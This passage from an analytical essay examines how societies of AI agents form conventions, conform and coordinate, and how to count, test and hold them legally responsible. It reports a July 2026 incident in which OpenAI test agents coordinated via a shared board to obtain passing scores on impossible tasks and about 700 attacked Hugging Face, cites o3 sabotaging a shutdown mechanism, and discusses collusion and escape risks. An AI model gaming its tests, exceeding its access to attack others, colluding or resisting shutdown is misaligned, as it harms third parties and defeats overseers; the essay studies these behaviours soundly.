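Easier tasks had the same problem. Li and colleagues posted 103 simple arithmetic problems, with the necessary numbers spread over several comments, and 93 got no reply from ordinary members. When agents did try to solve one, they were right 11 times out of 12. When agents only had to continue a number sequence, 35 of 50 posts got no reply, and only six of the 17 comments on the rest gave a correct next number.

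This is good evidence that numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence. It isn't evidence that two million agents couldn't solve the problems, because hardly any of them tried. It also isn't an equal-budget test, since the society did almost no work on most of the questions. A human social network would probably leave most difficult mathematics questions unanswered too.

According to the website Envisioning, the August 2026 study SwarmWorld compared societies of agents that shared a world with the best results of agents searching alone. The societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but agents searching alone remained competitive at producing the single best object. Agents mostly started reusing a technology after seeing an existing object rather than after hearing about it from another agent, which is an example of stigmergy, like Hayek's woodland path.

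Downes (2026) quotes what appears to be the same paper as claiming only "a bounded form of swarm advantage". Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining many technologies together. Some agents came to specialise in exploring, building or maintaining without being assigned those roles.

The division matters for Singer and Garzino Demo's prediction. SwarmWorld gives little reason to prefer a society to many separate searches if a deep discovery is one exceptional idea, but the society has an advantage if the discovery depends on a wide stock of methods that later researchers can use.

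### When is talking worth the tokens?

A message between agents is worthwhile if it gives the reader something the reader couldn't have produced with the same number of tokens. On HiddenBench that was a fact only the sender had, and on DocSweep it was the contents of documents the reader had no room for. On a long proof it may be a finished step. An opinion on a question both agents can see rarely meets this standard, especially if the agents are copies of one model.

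The effort of organising a group can also outweigh the benefit. The same 27-billion-parameter agents beat pass@n when the researchers appointed a hub, but not when the agents negotiated their own hubs, and agents that did well in teams of ten did worse in a team of 100. Moltbook's agents could combine one another's numbers correctly, but they almost never did. So a developer who wants a group to outperform its members has to decide what the agents will pass on and who will read it, or find agents that can work this out efficiently.

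Diversity could make more messages worth reading, because a message from a different model is more likely to contain something the recipient missed. The results for mixed teams in the flag game are encouraging, but Pavlova and Tanaka compared them with teams built from a single model, not with the same mix of agents working apart. A direct test of Singer and Garzino Demo's prediction would compare mixed teams with the same agents working apart on open research problems, using the same number of tokens in both conditions.

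## Group behaviour that tests of single AI agents miss

Working together can change what agents choose as well as how well they perform. A developer might test a model alone, find no preference between two options, and then discover that groups of agents running on that model nearly always settle on the same one. The group's choice might still be predictable from the individual agents, because an agent that shows no preference at the start may respond unevenly to what other agents do. A test of its first choice would miss that.

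### The letter that wins

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studies groups of language-model agents playing a naming game. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent can see what happened in its last five games, but the instructions don't mention a group, and nobody rewards the group for agreeing.

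Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters came to share a single letter, whichever of four models they ran on. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. The convention formed without anyone planning it, like Hayek's woodland path.

Some letters won much more often than others, although equally good letters should win equally often. In some cases the agents already had a preference. For example, when the list was the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first turn, and their groups always settled on A. But groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured some of the ten letters even though single agents had shown no significant preference on their first turn.

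To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 48.7% in their second, both consistent with no preference. In their third game, they chose M 56.3% of the time. By then the agents had histories, and they treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q equally often, but the agents chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Since agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded, M's small lead tended to grow.

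So it is only partly true that the group had a bias its members lacked. The members were biased in how they responded to certain histories, though not in their first choice.

The researchers also tested how firmly a group held to its convention by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. The number needed to convert everyone else varied widely. In one case, a single committed agent in a group of 48 was enough, while another took 16 out of 24. The letter that groups already tended to favour was harder to dislodge. Groups running on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In a similar experiment on people, the threshold was about 25%.

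### Were the agents acting out a known result?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that these conventions were spontaneous. Research on such games is probably in the models' training data, so the agents may have been reproducing it. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to a range of models, most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. They also thought the game's rules made agreement unsurprising, because agents keep a choice that has just matched another agent's.

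In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli pointed out that the models treated the game as having only two players. In a larger group, sticking to the first successful letter could prevent agreement, because different pairs would get stuck on different letters. If the agents had been following a script that ended in a stable convention, a committed minority should not have been able to overturn that convention.

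The reply is convincing about the script. It doesn't show that the agents' habits are independent of their training data, and probably nothing could. But the origin of an agent's habits doesn't affect whether we can predict the group's behaviour from them. Recognising a coordination game also doesn't explain why M beats Q.

### A table of every response

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) came close to answering whether a group's behaviour can be predicted from its members' individual responses. The researchers obtained a model's probability of choosing each of two words for every possible memory, then simulated groups whose members chose words according to those probabilities. The simulated groups behaved much like groups of real agents, so the individual responses and the rule for pairing agents were enough to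 reproduce the group's behaviour.

For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation. If $s_k$ is the share of agents with memory $k$, and $T_{ij \to k}$ is the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$, then

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij \to k}\, s_i s_j - s_k.$$

The only information about the group in the equation is how many agents have each memory. The group's bias is therefore weakly emergent, and an individualist can explain all of it.

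But a table like this soon becomes impractical. With two words, each game has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers five games can have $4^5 = 1{,}024$ different full memories. With ten words it can have $100^5$, or ten billion. Real agents read long messages instead of single words, so nobody could list everything they might respond to. It may be easier to run the group and see what happens.

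Flint and colleagues found that groups could strengthen their members' initial preferences, create new ones or reverse them. Agents running on a Llama model initially preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents running on each of four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups running on two of the models settled on "her" and groups running on the other two on "his".

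Size also affected how predictable a group was. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which word wins. In a large group these chance effects tend to cancel out, and beyond a certain size every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Someone who knew everything about the agents could therefore predict a large group's word with near certainty, but could give only probabilities for a small group.

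### A thousand agents and a magnet

Agents in the naming game learn about one partner at a time, whereas those in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) saw what every other agent had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the others' current choices and asked it to choose again. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), which covers the version published in *Science Advances* in 2026, reports that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to follow the majority.

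Let $m$ be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, an agent's chance of choosing the first option roughly followed the formula

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

The researchers call $\beta$ the majority force. Suppose 60 of 100 agents favour the first option, so that $m = 0.2$. If $\beta$ is 2, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.69, so the majority tends to grow. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, so the majority tends to shrink. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at $\beta = 1$.

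Complete agreement requires a stronger force. When everyone agrees, an agent that chooses again still dissents with probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents will therefore average less than one dissenter only if $\beta$ is greater than about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the group grew. Agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $\beta$ was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group the researchers tested.

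Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the way most of the others do. $\beta$ is an inverse temperature in that model, so a hot magnet loses its alignment just as a group with a weak majority force does. The comparison supports List and Spiekermann's case for group-level explanation, because very different language models produce the same pattern and a researcher needs only $\beta$ and the size of the group to predict it. It doesn't support the idea of a group mind, since magnets follow the same formula and nobody thinks they have minds. $\beta$ also measures how a single agent responds to a list of other agents' choices.

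De Marzo told Öz that the experiment showed "a basic ingredient" of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Some of the groups of agents were larger than the 150 to 300 people often thought to be the limit for a stable human social network. But people have to keep up relationships, whereas these agents only read a list.

Following the majority can also override a preference that every agent has. Suppose we add a bias $h$ to the formula, giving $\tfrac{1}{2}[\tanh(\beta m + h) + 1]$, with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.42$. An agent whose peers are evenly split chooses the first option 70% of the time. But if nearly all its peers have chosen the second option, it will probably choose that too. A large group can therefore remain for a very long time with about 93% of its members on the second option. If the first option is the harmless one, a test of a single agent would make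 the group seem safer than it is.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested the same kind of model on groups of 20 to 500 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. As groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, unlike in most of the older models De Marzo and colleagues studied, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be slightly more likely to get stuck on an option their members would not otherwise favour.

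### Conforming to peers who are not there

An agent may also respond to who its peers are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. They varied whether the peers supposedly belonged to the model's own group, and measured how often the model switched from its own answer to the peers'.

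| Peers giving the wrong answer | Conformity when answering directly | Conformity when reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| No group named | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same group as the model | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Different group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The groups could be AI and human, different families of models, or "Blue" and "Green". The meaningless colour labels had the largest effect, cutting conformity to 4.2% when the peers were in the other colour group. In an earlier experiment on people, conformity was 32% when no group was named, 58% when the peers were from the person's own group and 8% when they were from another group. The models were therefore less responsive to group labels than people were.

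People usually find it easier to resist a majority when one peer gives the right answer, but such a peer could make the model conform more. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and one peer from the other group gave the right answer, conformity rose to 21.4%.

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effect of group membership, and the differences in the last column are not statistically significant. The experiment also contained no real group, since the peers were scripted and could not react to the model. It measured how one agent responds to a supposed group, which is only part of what we need to predict how a real group would behave. An experiment would need peers that can react to show whether a small increase in conformity grows or dies out.

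### The agents that found one another

A much larger group formed by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant each one to work alone. Some of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and many of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

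About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and their common aim was to get a passing score anyway.

The agents soon divided up the work. Early messages were often requests for help, but agents increasingly shared findings and took on parts of larger projects. One agent received its predecessor's notes and became a coordinator, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. The attack had several other coordinators, and this one did not lead it.

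The agents also developed conventions. They marked shared resources with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and some later signed their messages. Agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes at least twice. Nobody wrote to the first one. About five hours later, another agent made its own because it found the board too crowded, and other agents eventually copied the idea.

The rules didn't always work. Some agents ignored HOLD notices, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. But a veto could also restrain an agent. One agent asked the others whether it should email a stranger to request access to some data, and decided not to after another objected on ethical grounds.

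Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others. One had promised to take such a risk and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." When it later tried to delay, another agent reminded it of its promise, and it apparently decided to go ahead.

The investigators think the agents achieved some things that a single agent probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time, but they did not base this judgement on a comparison. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and warned that its analysis may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

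### A board, a tribe, a mind or a habit

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the agents created a social order that then gave them reasons to act. He calls this order "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board where the agents wrote. It outlasted particular agents, contained different roles and affected what later agents did. He calls the process self-transcendence, meaning that something a group produces comes to confront its members as if from outside. His best example is the agent that kept its promise.

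He says a single-agent explanation is always incomplete, because explaining what one agent did requires knowing what others had assigned, promised and established. He is right if such an explanation may mention only the agent and its original task, but few individualists want to restrict themselves in this way. They would treat the other agents' messages like a rumour in a bank run, as part of the situation each individual responds to. He doesn't claim that the Board is anything more than the agents and their interactions, or that it meets the usual conditions for a group agent.

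The agents' stated reasons also suggest that the Board's authority played a limited part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues used an AI analysis to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time:

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the system that scored the tests | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
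| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Most of these agents had a reason connected with their own task, and a minority mentioned an assignment or the good of the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Grinbaum acknowledges that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

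In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) thinks the agents formed a tribe, not a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member responds to its neighbours. A tribe also has shared norms, ideals that members make sacrifices for, and institutions that preserve its ways. Morris sees the HOLD notices, the risky experiments and the signed messages as signs of all three, and says these features developed spontaneously in the same steps as in human evolution.

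His description fits much of what the agents did, but the comparison with evolution is weak. Humans had to develop promises and vetoes, whereas these agents had learned from text full of them. The attack also looked partly like a swarm. After one agent reported a breakthrough, the share of active agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, compares swarms of AI agents to a bee colony. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, he says bees may be "better viewed as having one single mind". If this is also true of the agents, a single set of goals and beliefs should predict what they did. Their common aim supports this view. But agents overwrote each other's work, gave conflicting instructions and twice invented the same kind of mailbox, which suggests that information spread poorly among them. Most of them were also copies of one model, and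 copies may act alike because they have the same tendencies, even if they don't share a mind.

Training may explain more than any of these comparisons. In interviews reported by the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from peers disrupted their work. On this account, the agents in July organised themselves because training had taught them to cooperate. Such training might also help explain why they behaved so differently from the agents on Moltbook, which mostly ignored one another, although the Moltbook agents also had no common task.

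This resembles Wilson's social manifestation thesis, since each agent has a disposition that appears only in a group. But the account may not apply to most of the agents in the attack. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had "in certain cases" been trained to collaborate, and the investigation did not cover how training had affected their behaviour. A general disposition to cooperate also wouldn't explain why the agents chose these projects and conventions. Brown's account and Grinbaum's can both be true, because agents trained to respond to their peers would be especially likely to treat a shared assignment as a reason to act.

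### Running the agents again

The most useful comparison would give the same agents the same tasks but no way to exchange messages. If only 1% of 1,200 lone agents, or about 12, tried to attack an outside company, and about 700 did so when they could exchange messages, the messages would account for most of the difference. If hundreds did so alone, the group would matter much less. The agents that never found the board in July are a poor substitute for this test, because the agents that found it were more likely to have impossible tasks.

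Researchers could also show a new agent a fixed copy of the board from a particular hour and see whether it joined in. This would be a small version of the table Flint and colleagues made. If the responses of many such agents predicted how the real group developed, then knowing the agents, their messages and who read them would be enough. Grinbaum could accept that result, because he does not say the Board is irreducible.

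Other changes would help to separate the four explanations:

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A social order that gives reasons (Grinbaum) | Keep the factual messages but remove the assignments, promises and HOLD notices | Fewer agents join projects or take risks for others |
| A tribe (Morris) | Keep the messages but say that their writers belong to another group | Fewer agents help them or follow their norms |
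| Something like a single mind (Krueger) | Remove or mislead some agents during the run | The others make up for it and pursue the same goal |
| Habits from training (Brown's account) | Compare versions of a model trained with and without other agents | Only the version trained with others organises itself |

The last comparison is the hardest for outsiders to make, because only the developer can train the two versions. The test for a single mind is a form of the causal test of agency, but agents that each pursued the same goal separately might also pass it.

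It may be impossible to repeat the July incident exactly. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model that most of the agents used, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either.

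## What each view implies for counting, testing and governing AI agents

Counting the members of a human group is easy because each person has one body and one memory. Many AI agents are copies of a single model, so it is often unclear what counts as one individual. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. Someone lets a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's speed, and others consult a service that runs on GPT-7. Small Qwen agents probe nearby networks, and an Alexa device coordinates with them all. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. According to the records, an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)"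 approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

### Eighteen Claudes or one?

The story has eighteen Claudes, including the original. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways to define an AI "self": as the weights (the numbers that training fixes in a model), an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a whole system built around a model. The main definitions give very different counts.

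| What the individual is | How many the eighteen Claudes are | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One, together with every other copy of that model in the world | The same weights behave very differently in different conversations |
| The hardware running the model | It depends on how the provider divides up the work | One machine can serve many conversations, and one conversation can use many machines |
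| The running instance in one conversation | 18 | A conversation can switch to another model halfway through |
| The persona | One if the same character counts once wherever it appears, otherwise 18 or more | The evidence about what personas are inside a model is preliminary |
| The whole system | One, which also includes the Qwen agents and perhaps Alexa | It is unclear where the system ends |

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. If a provider switches models during the conversation, Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same entity, while Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, think a new one has replaced it.

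Their disagreement depends on what connects one step of a conversation to the next. A language model writes one token at a time. Jonathan Birch has argued that only the transcript and the unchanged weights link these steps, and that these are too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also reuses the results of its earlier internal processing. A different model couldn't use those results, even if it read the same transcript. When Llama 3 70B predicts the 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 separate links, each carrying 128 numbers, to the previous 100 positions.

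This is a good reason to think that switching models matters. It is a weaker answer to Birch, because the same model could recompute all those results from the transcript. Copying the transcript to a second instance would give that instance the same connections to the past, so one conversation would have two equally good successors.

Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, because researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. If someone had tricked the Claude that approved the route into playing a criminal, then on a persona view it would be a different individual from the other seventeen, although all eighteen have the same weights.

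### Counting by goals

Arbel and colleagues want a count that the law can use, so they set aside consciousness and personhood and count coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about her sister, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does and take the punishment while Betty carries on. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both, as if they were a single agent.

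By this rule, the number of Claudes depends on what they would do for one another. Suppose one copy could finish its speed test sooner by using bandwidth that another copy needs. The two belong to the same agent if the first copy waits because it wants the connection fixed and doesn't mind which copy fixes it, but they are separate if it only wants to finish its own test. Arbel and colleagues admit that these agents are very hard to find in a swarm, since copies can behave alike for different reasons.

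Shared goals also don't guarantee shared knowledge. Suppose one copy noticed that the fast network belonged to a defence contractor, and another copy approved the route without noticing. If the two are one agent, did that agent know? Arbel and colleagues draw on a view they trace to John Locke, that mental states belong to the same thinker only if they tend to interact in the right way. On that view, whether the agent knew would depend on whether the first copy's discovery would normally have reached the second. A US appeals court was stricter with a company in 1987. It upheld the Bank of New England's conviction even though the trial judge had told the jury to add together what separate employees knew.

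The count also matters for safety. If every instance of a model shares the same goals, closing one conversation hardly affects those goals, but an instance with its own goal has a reason to resist being closed. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt warned that this was their only copy and it would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because the warning also made the shutdown sound more final. But if their interpretation is right for some models, a promise to preserve a model's weights, which Anthropic has made, would reassure only an agent whose goals would be preserved along with the weights.

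### A debate inside one model

Even a single instance of a model can look like a group. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these workings often read like an argument between several people. They gave 8,262 problems to models including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and used another language model to look for signs of conversation. After allowing for length, R1's output was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to include questions followed by answers. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

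The judging model counted the speakers fairly well in human debates with the names removed. This doesn't show that R1's workings contain separate speakers, because those debates were certain to have them.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style improves reasoning. In a smaller model derived from R1, they located a pattern of internal activity that appears with words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model attempted 1,024 puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The model solved 27.1% of the puzzles with the pattern unchanged, 54.8% with it strengthened and 23.8% with it weakened.

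The large increase is good evidence that the pattern can cause better reasoning. The small decrease suggests that the model's normal accuracy did not depend much on the pattern. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results against the target about six more times per problem, but a person working alone who says "Oh, that's wrong" is also checking. In the study's statistical analysis, extra checking and similar habits accounted for only part of the gain, but a language model counted those habits.

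A training experiment also supports the conversational format. The researchers first trained small models on correct solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues, and then rewarded them for right answers. Early in the second stage, a Qwen model trained on dialogues reached 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for one trained on monologues. Later in that stage, a Llama model trained on dialogues reached 40%, compared with 18% for one trained on monologues. However, a Qwen model that skipped the first stage eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one, and became more conversational as it did so.

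Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The results fit one agent better. Every "voice" can read everything the others have written, and the same weights produce them all. Nobody has run the voices separately, so there is no baseline of members working apart, and there is no evidence that a voice would pursue a goal of its own if the others disagreed. A persona view might count several individuals if each voice turned out to be a stable character inside the model. Strengthening the conversational pattern did activate a wider range of features connected with personality, but this does not show that the voices are stable characters. For now, the study describes something close to Mead's account of thinking as a conversation that one person has internally.

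### Testing models and testing systems

People who explain groups by their members will mainly want to test and train individual models. This is practical, because a developer can improve every copy of a model by correcting one set of weights. But the tests also have to include messages from other agents, because groups can develop biases from the way agents respond to one another.

They also have to allow for the number of copies. Suppose a model breaks into somebody's network in 1% of runs. If eighteen copies act independently, the probability that at least one does so is $1-0.99^{18}$, or about 17%. If the first copy to break in can persuade the others to do the same, there may be many more break-ins than a 1% rate would produce. SB 53, a California law, requires large AI developers to assess the risk that a model will escape their control. Arbel and colleagues point out that it does not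 specify how to attribute an escape when the model is running as millions of instances.

Those who give priority to the collective will want to test the assembled system and its rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, from conflict and collusion. Collusion shows most clearly why testing one model at a time may fail. Two pricing agents could each be honest with customers and obey every instruction, yet learn that both their owners earn more when neither cuts prices. Testing either agent alone would not reveal the collusion, because it would begin only once the two interacted.

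Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), argue that general intelligence could first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has it. They propose letting agents trade in controlled markets, with audits, reputations and human oversight. This scheme also needs a solution to the counting problem, because an agent with a bad reputation could otherwise copy itself and start again with a clean record.

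*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, roughly defined as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Testing each model separately for safety could fail to detect superintelligence that arose this way. So far, though, larger groups of agents have not reliably outperformed smaller ones.

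Developers cannot test every system. Ten models make 45 different pairs and 120 different groups of three, and changing their instructions or tools creates still more systems. So developers need to know which problems they can solve by improving the models and which require better rules.

### Better members or better rules?

In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) compared groups that had an "institution" with stronger models that didn't. An institution here is a set of rules about who sees and reports what, which reports the group accepts, how it updates its shared record and how the final decision-maker sees that record. In many of the experiments, Han also kept the procedure but corrupted the signal it relied on, for example by making agents' credentials useless as a guide to their expertise. If a group did just as well with the corrupted signal, the rule didn't explain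 its performance.

In one experiment, agents had to pick the right answer from 12 options using clues on 16 cards. Each agent ran on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, received some of the cards and copied them into a shared table. The group was right 26% of the time when three agents saw two cards each, and always right when four agents saw four different cards each, covering all 16. The four-agent group scored 58 percentage points higher than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that made the same number of calls but worked without the group's rules.

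The other experiments located different problems:

| Problem | What helped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several reports repeated one mistake | A rule that checked reports against the original records | Small models beat the 70-billion-parameter model by 68 points |
| Simulated agents gained by misreporting | Auditing 10% of reports | Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 53.5%, and was 13.5 points above that of more capable agents without audits |
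| Audits could not detect false reports | Nothing that Han tried | Penalties had no effect at any level |
| Agents had to keep track of updates, experts or unreliable reports | In some cases, a stronger model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot |
| The group had to find the relevant passages in a text | A trained selection model | It found 7 points more of the relevant evidence than a hand-written rule did |
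| The final agent could not make good use of the shared record | Showing it the same passages in order | Accuracy rose by 6.7 points |

A more capable model can replace a rule if it can achieve the same result with the information it already has. But it can't use a clue it never receives, and it may be unable to detect that five reports all repeat one error. In those cases, someone has to change what information the agents receive or which reports they accept.

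Han's tasks were mostly artificial, and they gave the rules advantages that are hard to arrange elsewhere, such as reports that could easily be checked against a card. A claim about which network a router is using is much harder to check. The dishonest agents were simulated, and when Han gave real language models a chance to misreport, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rests on only ten matched runs of each task, but it is still a good reason to retest a system with and without its rules whenever a developer upgrades the model, since a rule that the old model needed may only slow the new one down.

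Both sides in the dispute about explanation can accept these findings, since a rule about who reads what is a relation between members. But a developer would be wrong to conclude from individualism that better models are the only remedy, or to keep adding rules because groups matter.

### Treating the system as an agent

A third approach is to ask whether each system is an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares AI systems with companies, since both are non-human and can pursue goals. According to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List builds on the conditions for agency he set out with Pettit and thinks an agent's hardware can be biological, social or electronic.

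For the system in the story, this means asking whether the eighteen Claudes and their helpers maintain a common picture of the network, aim at a faster connection, and correct one another when something goes wrong. An investigator could give one copy a false speed reading and see whether the others noticed and worked around it. If they did, the system would be a reasonable candidate for a group agent, and the best place to fix its behaviour might be its shared memory or its coordinator. If each copy just finished its own job, investigators should look for the agent that went wrong.

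List also recommends that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have designed it to act as a moral agent or someone has accepted liability for what it does. The second condition is much easier to check.

Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency. Lawyers can treat a company as able to sign contracts and answer in court without deciding whether it has intentions. Giving a single AI system the same legal standing would be controversial, but companies are non-human collectives that routinely have it. So a group of AI agents might fit into existing law more easily than one agent would.

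### Who answers for the break-in?

Many legal scholars would hold only people and firms responsible. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties "among *human beings*". That requires what they call thin identity, a reliable link from each action by an AI to some person or firm. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities for similar reasons. The link is often missing for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported unauthorised AI actions, but Fourie notes that nobody has attributed them to either company as a whole or to particular developers.

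Arbel and colleagues think the link to people is necessary but not sufficient. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, which may have been unable to foresee the crime. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent may have chosen and instructed it carefully and still be unable to review each of its decisions. They therefore want the law to be able to penalise AI agents directly. This requires thick identity, a way of sorting agents into lasting units with coherent goals.

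One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. It could hold money, sign contracts and go to court, but only actions carrying its digital certificate would count as its own. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals, which would give them a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources and close. The law wouldn't have to identify coherent groups of agents, because the agents would sort themselves into such groups over time.

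This scheme ingeniously avoids a question that philosophers have not been able to settle, but the router story shows a weakness. A seller or a bank can insist on seeing a certificate, but an agent that joined the contractor's network without permission would not be asked for one and would have every reason to leave it off. The scheme therefore suits contracts and payments better than break-ins, unless the law also denied computing power and network access to agents without certificates.

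Fines also work badly on a company with few assets. Suppose an A-corp has $10,000 and could make another $20,000 by doing something that causes $1 million of damage. If it has an even chance of being caught, it will end up with either $30,000 or nothing. The average is $15,000, more than it started with, so the fine does not deter it. Lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, as they do for some dangerous businesses. An A-corp's shared goals may also be bad, and being well organised might make it better than a disorganised swarm at getting away with a crime.

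### The objection that AI agents have no goals

All these attempts to deter AI agents assume that the agents have goals. Some critics say that AI agents are only tools, and that the goals belong to the people who use them. Others accept talk of an AI agent's goals as a figure of speech at most. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez, whom Fourie discusses, argues that only individuals with conscious minds really have intentions, and that people merely talk "as if" a company had them. That argument applies at least as well to a group of programs. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that present language models are not agents, because an agent has to maintain itself and set its own norms, as living things do.

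Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument depends only on how agents behave. An AI agent asked to organise a poetry reading chooses the venue and the guests, and changes its plans when something goes wrong. Its aims come from its training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, and nobody knows exactly how these combine. If the agent reliably avoids plans that carry a penalty, a penalty can deter it, whether or not it really wants anything.

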